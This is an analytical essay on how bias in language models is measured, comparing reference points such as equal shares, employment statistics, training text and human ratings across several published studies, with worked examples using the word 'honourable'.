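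A baseline can be useful even if nobody thinks every score should be zero. *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes* (2025) reports how often models cast different groups in negative roles when writing debates, and uses an even share of 20 per cent as its baseline. In debates on terrorism, the models gave the negative role to Arabs more than 80 per cent of the time in 27 of 28 combinations of model and language, and 78.5 per cent of the time in the other. A researcher could move the baseline a long way and still conclude that this is a strong stereotype.

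Problems arise when researchers treat the baseline as the correct answer. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) compares how models rate speakers of Straattaal, a Dutch street language, and speakers of another variety of Dutch, and calls a difference of zero "neutral, unbiased". For social class, the ratings differed by more than 40 units on average in most of the models, which may well reflect prejudice. But the study also uses zero as the baseline for age. Straattaal is spoken mainly by young people, so a model that rates its speakers as younger is probably right.

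A training target needs more justification than a measurement baseline, because training changes the model. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, show how developers can limit the target to cases where it makes sense. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender and sorted them into three kinds. In invariant pairs, both people should get the same answer; in dependent pairs, the answer has to take the group into account; and in agnostic pairs, either approach is acceptable. The team trained for equality only on the invariant pairs.

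The training relied on a reward model, a second program that scores the language model's answers so that it can learn to give better ones. The reward model gave the same answer a higher score when the prompt mentioned a white person or a man. Demir and colleagues took the answers to both prompts, swapped the words for race or gender where necessary, and scored them all under a single prompt. They then penalised the language model for any gap between the average scores. Ordinary training made answers more helpful but increased the differences between groups. With the new method, the model kept most of the gain in helpfulness, and the differences still grew, but more slowly. When the training also included dependent pairs, without the equality penalty, the answers to them did not get worse.

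This target is closer to swap invariance than to HELM's equal shares, and it avoids most of the objections based on meaning, history and real differences. Someone must still judge which pairs are invariant. Demir and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are contestable, and they plan to release the prompts without the evaluation rubrics. Equal average scores can also hide unequal descriptions, such as praising women for kindness and men for judgement, if the reward model scores the two qualities equally. Counting descriptors and comparing the counts with an equal baseline could reveal the difference.

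## Other reference points and how they change the verdict

Besides equality, researchers have compared models with employment statistics, the text a model learned from, and people's judgements. An output that counts as biased relative to one of these references can count as unbiased, or biased in the opposite direction, relative to another.

### Bias as distance from a stated reference

In *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, Bommasani and Liang imagine a translation program that exactly reproduces the properties of its training text. The program has no bias relative to that text, but it may be very biased relative to a standard drawn from society, because the text itself may depart from that standard. They conclude that nobody can meaningfully measure bias without first stating what an unbiased result would be, and they criticize earlier tests for treating bias as absolute.

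They define social bias as the divergence between a concept's observed associations with a set of groups and its reference associations. Measuring it takes three steps:

1. For each group, compute how strongly the concept is associated with it.
2. Divide these numbers by their total, which turns them into shares.
3. Measure the distance between the shares and the reference distribution.

HELM's association score follows the same steps with the uniform distribution as its reference, but two details differ. Bommasani and Liang don't halve the sum of absolute differences, so their figures are twice HELM's. Their measure for text also counts each three-sentence passage once, and only if it contains words for a single group, so several pronouns for the same person in one passage count only once.

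They also prove that several older scores, which subtract one group's association from the other's, are special cases of their measure with equal shares as the reference. Researchers who used those scores were therefore using equal shares as their reference, whether or not they said so.

The philosopher Thomas Kelly defends a related view in *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), that bias typically involves a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. A formula can't establish that a norm is genuine, because any distribution can go into the third step above, including one that nobody has a reason to match. A developer could use last year's version of a model as the reference and report that this year's version has no bias. On Kelly's account, that result would show that the model is unbiased only if the model ought to write as it did last year.

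Stating the reference point makes clear what an argument about equality is about, though it doesn't settle the argument. Two researchers can agree on every count of "honourable" in a model's output and still disagree about whether the model is biased, because they accept different norms.

### One output and four references

Suppose 66 per cent of a model's uses of "honourable" go with men and 34 per cent with women. The table gives the distance on HELM's scale from four references. After the British general election of July 2024, women held 263 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons, or 40.5 per cent. After the election of 1997, they held 120 of 659. The figure for the training text is invented.

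| Reference | Men's share in the reference | Distance | Direction of the lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 50% | 0.16 | towards men |
| House of Commons, 2024 | 59.5% | 0.065 | towards men |
| Training text | 75% | 0.09 | towards women |
| House of Commons, 1997 | 81.8% | 0.16 | towards women |

A developer who wanted equality would train this model to use the word more often for women, while one who wanted it to match the training text would train it to use the word less often for them. An unsigned score does not show this difference in direction, since the distances from equality and from the Parliament of 1997 are both 0.16.

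The two rows for Parliament also show how much a reference can depend on its date. For a model trained on several decades of debates, no single House of Commons is the right reference. The number of seats may be the wrong statistic anyway, because members who speak often or attract a lot of comment are called "honourable" more than others.

Another difficulty is that the word has two senses, which a program that only counts words can't tell apart. Suppose somebody sorted the uses and found that 60 of every 100 were parliamentary titles and 40 were judgements of character. A researcher could then use the 2024 Parliament as the reference for the titles and, for lack of a better one, equality for the judgements. Men's share in the combined reference would be 0.6 × 59.5 + 0.4 × 50, or 55.7 per cent, and the model's distance from it would be 0.10.

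Small samples make the verdicts even less certain. If the 66 per cent came from 100 independent uses, the usual margin of error would be about nine percentage points either way. The output would then differ clearly from equality, barely from the training text, and not detectably from the Parliament of 2024. With 1,000 uses, the margin would shrink to about three points, and the output would differ from all four references.

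### Base rates

A base-rate reference compares a model's associations with the actual makeup of the group a word describes. Unlike a comparison with equality, it can show whether the model exaggerates a real difference. If a model portrays 90 per cent of the people in some job as women, its distance from equality is 0.4 whether the true share is 60 per cent or 90. But a model that matches the true share passes even if discrimination produced that share. For "honourable", the method works only when the word is a title, because no census records moral traits.

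*Bias Out-of-the-Box* (Kirk, Jun and colleagues, 2021) collected 396,000 completions of prompts such as "The woman works as a" from the small version of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019). The results look bad when measured against an equal split between men and women. More than 90 per cent of the software engineers in the completions were men, and only writers, reporters and sales representatives came out roughly even.

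The same results look mild when compared with American employment figures for 2019. Kirk and colleagues had prompted GPT-2 equally often about men and women, so they first adjusted its output to match the make-up of the workforce. GPT-2 then overestimated women's share by an average of 8.7 percentage points in jobs where they hold less than a quarter of the posts, and underestimated it by 6.5 points in jobs where they hold more than three quarters. Its output was therefore somewhat closer to parity than the actual workforce for most jobs. The researchers suggest that people may write more about exceptions, such as men who work as secretaries.

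However, the share of women among nurses is a different base rate from the share of nurses among women, and GPT-2 did much worse on the second kind. A researcher who checked only the gender balance within each job would have missed this. GPT-2 gave 11 per cent of women the job of nurse, when the true figure was about 4 per cent. The five most common jobs accounted for 41 per cent of the jobs it gave to women, against 17 per cent in reality. For men, the figures were 24 and 10 per cent. It also gave 4 per cent of Buddhist men the job of monk. Kirk and colleagues calculate that each of the roughly 1,000 Buddhist centres and monasteries in the United States would need more than 70 monks to reach that level.

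### Two marks for the same model

A researcher can report how a model compares with both equality and base rates. *Measuring Normative and Descriptive Biases in Language Models Using Census Data* (Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal, 2023) does this for ten models in English, French and Norwegian. In sentences about occupations, the models filled blanks with words such as "she" or "the uncle". The normative score is the percentage of occupations for which a model's split between women and men is no more uneven than 55–45. The descriptive score is the percentage for which the model and national statistics agree on whether the job is mostly female, mostly male or balanced. A higher score is better on both.

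| Model and country | Normative score | Descriptive score |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, United States | 12.46 | 48.88 |
| BERT-large, United Kingdom | 13.73 | 40.43 |
| RoBERTa-large, United Kingdom | 0.00 | 34.56 |
| CamemBERT, France | 10.46 | 34.10 |

Every model did better on the descriptive score, but the breakdown by type of job makes it doubtful that some of them had learned anything about the labour market. In the United Kingdom, RoBERTa-large matched none of the balanced or mostly male jobs, only those held mostly by women. The simplest explanation is that it labelled every job female and was right about a third of the time. CamemBERT matched only jobs held mostly by men. A model can do reasonably well on a base-rate test by giving the same answer for every job, so Touileb and colleagues were wise to publish the breakdown.

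### A score that pulls towards fifty-fifty

*LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions* (Shrestha and Srinivasan, 2025) provides the sharpest contrast between the two references. It defines bias as deviation from whatever distribution an application calls for. Equality might suit one use, while a health chatbot might need to reflect real differences between men and women. Shrestha and Srinivasan took 225 occupations from 2024 US labour statistics and compared eight models with both references on a test set of 45. Their score is half the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the reference shares and the model's shares, averaged over the occupations. The table gives six of the results.

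| Model | Score against equality | Score against labour statistics |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.032 | 0.107 |
| BERT-base | 0.096 | 0.136 |
| BERT-large | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0004 | 0.123 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0009 | 0.118 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.002 | 0.116 |

The three versions of BERT, which fill in blanks, deviate from both equality and the labour statistics. Shrestha and Srinivasan conclude that the Llama and Qwen models, which write text one word at a time, show no bias relative to equality but notable bias relative to the labour statistics.

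The way they measured the newer models probably explains much of this result. For a model that fills in blanks, they used the probability of the gendered word. For the newer models, they used the loss on the whole sentence, a measure of how improbable the sentence is under the model, and converted the losses for the male and female versions into shares. They say this loss reflects perplexity, which depends on the average loss per word. If they used the average, the words that the two versions have in common dilute the difference between their losses.

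For example, suppose a model finds "my sister is a nurse" nine times as probable as "my brother is a nurse". Taken directly, those probabilities give shares of 90 and 10 per cent. If the sentence had eight words and the researcher averaged the loss over them, the ratio would shrink from 9 to its eighth root, about 1.32, and the shares would be 57 and 43 per cent. Most of the test sentences were about this long, and longer ones would shrink the difference more.

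The published scores fit this explanation. Measured against equality, a score of 0.0004 corresponds to shares about 2 percentage points from an even split, and 0.002 to about 4.5 points. So the models split almost every occupation nearly evenly, which almost guarantees a high score against the labour statistics. Women make up 92 per cent of dental assistants, for example, so a model that split that job evenly would score 0.21 for it. For occupations that are balanced, the newer models scored only 0.001 or 0.002. The study therefore doesn't show that Llama treats nurses and carpenters alike when it writes.

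The scores for the BERT models have a different problem. Shrestha and Srinivasan correct them for the prior, as Kurita and colleagues do, but compare them with labour statistics, which have no such correction. Suppose a model uses "he" 70 per cent of the time in general, but uses "he" and "she" equally often for a job that men and women hold in equal numbers. Its shares for that job match the labour statistics, but the corrected shares are 30 per cent male and 70 per cent female.

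Shrestha and Srinivasan also trained models towards each reference point. In the BERT models, training towards equality removed more than 98 per cent of the measured bias. Training two Llama models towards the labour statistics removed a little over half, and the scores for balanced occupations got slightly worse. The researchers caution that real-world figures often reflect systemic inequality, so anyone who uses them as a target should justify it case by case.

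### Whose base rate?

A base rate also depends on the place and population. When Bommasani and Liang measured the gender associations of professions in the English Wikipedia, nearly all matched American stereotypes, but "librarian" leaned male. They explain that most librarians in Wikipedia held high-ranking posts, such as Librarian of Congress, which men have historically filled. The American workforce is the wrong reference for this group. "Honourable" has the same problem, since the politicians and judges who appear in text are not a random sample of those who hold the title.

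*Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez, 2026) compares machine translations with employment figures from the Basque Country. Basque has no grammatical gender, and even its pronouns are neutral, so a program that translates "nurse" into Spanish or French usually has to pick a gender. Fifteen systems translated 1,827 Basque sentences about people at work. For translations into Spanish, the correlation with the employment figures was highest for GPT-5, at 0.49, and only 0.19 for Claude Sonnet 4.

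Even a system with a fairly high correlation can err consistently in one direction, and all 15 systems produced too many masculine forms. For example, women make up 96.5 per cent of housekeepers in the Basque Country, but together the systems used the masculine form in Spanish for roughly 85 per cent of the translations, about 24 times as often as that figure predicts.

Murillo and colleagues treat this as gender bias, but they point out that the masculine is also the default form in Spanish and French. A translator who didn't know the housekeeper's gender could follow that convention and depart from both equality and the employment figures. In Kelly's terms, the grammatical convention is itself a norm, and here it conflicts with the norm of accuracy about the workforce.

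### Training text

Comparing a model with its training text measures what the model adds or removes. This can detect amplification, where the model strengthens a bias in the text, but not prejudice that the model copies faithfully. If every honourable person in the training text were a man, the model could associate honour only with men and still score zero for bias.

This reference can be applied to "honourable" in any sense, because a researcher can count the word's uses in the training text just as in the output. The obstacle is getting access to that text. Bommasani and Liang used GPT-2 because they knew of no other model with public training text, public weights and a large public collection of its writing. They compared GPT-2's training text, its internal representations of that text, and 250,000 passages it wrote without a prompt. Compared with the training text, gender bias was greater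 in the representations and marginally lower in the passages.

Whether GPT-2 amplified bias depends on which part of the model one examines. Bommasani and Liang worry that further training for a particular task could bring out bias hidden in the model's representations. That is possible, but the experiment doesn't test it. For readers of GPT-2's unprompted writing, the mild reduction in bias is the more relevant finding.

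Most uses of a model also call for a narrower comparison than its whole training text. Suppose a model writes job references, and 66 per cent of its uses of "honourable" describe men. If that share is 75 per cent in the whole training text but 55 per cent in the job references it contains, the model leans towards women by 9 percentage points compared with the whole text, and towards men by 11 points compared with the references. The second comparison is more appropriate because it covers the same kind of writing, though job references may be too rare in the training text to give a reliable figure.

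Developers may also want a model to differ from its training text. They train chatbots further to keep them from writing like the average web page, and a difference may mean that this further training worked. The training text is a good reference for finding out where a bias came from, but using it as the standard for how a model should behave needs a separate argument.

### Human judgements

People's opinions can serve as a reference point even for moral traits. Psychologists have collected ratings of how masculine or feminine hundreds of adjectives seem, and a survey could do the same for "honourable". This comparison can show whether a model's stereotypes are stronger than those of the people surveyed, but it misses every stereotype they share. If those people picture a man 66 per cent of the time when they hear "honourable", the model in the example would score zero for bias.

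Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023), in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, compared this reference with base rates. They gave four models ambiguous sentences, such as "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late", and asked who was late. The occupations came from earlier studies in which English speakers rated how typically male or female each one was. They varied the order of the two jobs and the pronoun, so that a model that relied on gender would produce a different pattern from one that always chose the subject of the sentence, or always chose the nurse as more likely to be late.

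The models were 6.8 times as likely to choose the stereotypically female job as the male one when the pronoun was "she", and 3.4 times as likely to choose the male job when it was "he". They mentioned the ambiguity in only 5 per cent of their answers. When the sentence gave the doctor and the nurse names such as Mary and John, the models matched the pronoun to the right person at least 97 per cent of the time, so grammatical errors alone don't explain their choices.

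Kotek and colleagues then measured how closely the models' choices followed the ratings and the American employment figures. A value of 1 means the two rankings of the jobs agree perfectly.

| Pronoun | Agreement with people's ratings | Agreement with employment figures |
|---|---|---|
| "he" | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| "she" | 0.49 | 0.46 |

The models seem to follow beliefs about jobs more closely than facts about them, which is plausible because they learn from what people write. But the difference is small for "she", and the comparison covered only 30 occupations. The researchers also picked jobs that people had rated as clearly male or female, which may have favoured the ratings.

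Kotek and colleagues also find that the models exaggerate stereotypes about women's jobs beyond both references. They show this by plotting ratings from 1 to 7 against the percentage of times a model chose each job, with a straight line for perfect agreement. That line treats a rating of 4 as 50 per cent and a rating of 7 as 100 per cent, though the raters may not have meant this. A different conversion would change the measured amount of exaggeration but not the ranking of the jobs. A survey about "honourable" would have to ask directly for percentages, or for a choice between a man and a woman, to give a usable reference distribution.

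Human judgements also measure different things depending on the question asked. Asking people whom they picture when they read a word measures their stereotypes, while asking how often a fair writer would use it for women measures their ideals. Bommasani and Liang instead had five researchers decide which gender, if any, a profession was associated with in each of 40 passages. The researchers' agreement was high, at 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, but this doesn't mean people would agree on how often texts ought to describe women.

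### Moving a model towards a reference

Developers can make a model meet either standard, at least in simple cases. For *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023), Ganguli, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic gave models sentences such as one in which a nurse tells a patient that "his", "her" or "their" shift is about to end. Without special instructions, the probability of a female pronoun had a correlation of about 0.6 with the share of women in the job across 60 occupations.

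Ganguli and colleagues then told their largest model to avoid gender stereotypes and to reason first about how to do so, and the correlation fell to about 0. The model mostly used "their" and otherwise chose almost evenly between "his" and "her". When they told it to match the statistics, the correlation rose to nearly 1. They take no position on which outcome is better, saying it depends on the context.

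The instruction to match the statistics included the percentage for each job, such as a 90 per cent chance of a female pronoun for the nurse. The result shows that the model could follow a numerical instruction, but not whether it knew the base rates. For "honourable", someone would have to supply the number, which again raises the question of where to get it.

A correlation is also a loose test of either standard. A model that used "her" 45 per cent of the time for a job with no women, rising steadily to 55 per cent for a job with only women, would have a correlation of 1 while staying close to equality. A model that used "her" about 90 per cent of the time for every job, with small random variations, would have a correlation near 0. The correlation alone couldn't rule out either possibility for the largest model that Ganguli and colleagues tested, but their detailed results do.

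Reducing bias by one measure can increase it by another. Bommasani and Liang checked eight published attempts to remove bias from word embeddings. All eight had reduced bias by the measure their designers used, but seven had increased it by Bommasani and Liang's own measure.

One of the older measures looks faulty because it adds a word's similarities to "man" and "woman" instead of comparing them. If "scientist" has a similarity of 0.3 to each, the sum is 0.6. Changing the similarities to 0.4 for "man" and 0.1 for "woman" lowers the sum to 0.5, which counts as an improvement even though the word's similarity to "man" is now four times its similarity to "woman".

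Other reversals may simply result from how the measure is calculated. Bommasani and Liang divide by the total, so their measure is sensitive to proportions. Suppose a method reduces the similarities of "honourable" to male and female words from 0.30 and 0.24 to 0.05 and 0.03. The difference between them falls from 0.06 to 0.02, but the bias on their scale rises from 0.11 to 0.25. Both calculations use equality as the reference, and it isn't obvious which better describes what happened to the word. Bommasani and Liang doubt that training a model directly on their measure would make it less harmful, and they deliberately give no procedure for doing so.

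### One person at a time or two side by side

Even when equality is the baseline, the verdict can depend on whether a test compares people directly. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) rewrote existing bias tests in two forms. In the isolated form, a model judges one person or statement at a time, for example by deciding whether a school should hire Mary as a maths teacher. In the comparative form, it has to choose between Mary and James. Neither form includes enough information to justify a preference.

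The score is the difference between how often a model favours one group and how often it favours the other, so zero means parity. A model that chose men 66 per cent of the time would score 0.32. On a test about who should receive an advantage, Llama 3.1 70B showed almost no gender gap when it judged people separately (the isolated form). When it had to choose between a man and a woman (the comparative form), the gap was 0.77 in favour of women, so it picked the woman about 88 per cent of the time. On a test made from Reddit comments, the ten main models had gaps towards the stereotype of 0.02 to 0.16 in the isolated form and 0.51 to 0.82 in the comparative form.

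Part of this difference could come from the forced choice, which can turn a slight preference into the same answer every time. For the same reason, forced choices are a poor way to compare a model with base rates. Suppose a model estimates that an unnamed "honourable member" has a 59.5 per cent chance of being a man, which matches the share of men in the Parliament of 2024. If it has to guess, it will be right most often by always saying "a man". Its answers would be 100 per cent male and 0.405 away from the reference, even though its estimate was exactly right.

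Other results suggest that more than rounding is involved. When the researchers stopped asking the models to reason step by step, the comparative gaps shrank, and for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B the gap on StereoSet fell from 0.65 to 0.00. The step-by-step reasoning apparently let the model produce arguments for the stereotype. Many models also kept their preferences when told to answer at random. Asked which of two people was more likely to have made a toxic statement, Llama 3.1 70B chose the man almost every time, with or without that instruction. Letting the models decline to answer changed how often they made a choice, but the choices they did make often kept the same lean.

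The difference between the two forms disappeared when the prompt contained enough information to settle the question. This suggests that the problem is limited to ambiguous prompts, but a test of "honourable" would often be ambiguous, because people's conduct seldom settles which of them is more honourable. Marcuzzi and colleagues recommend comparative tests for uncovering hidden preferences and advise against comparative uses where the evidence is ambiguous. By that reasoning, if a company's model writes one job reference at a time, a side-by-side test could make it look more biased than it is in that use. An isolated test could understate the bias if a committee used the same model to rank nominees for an honour.
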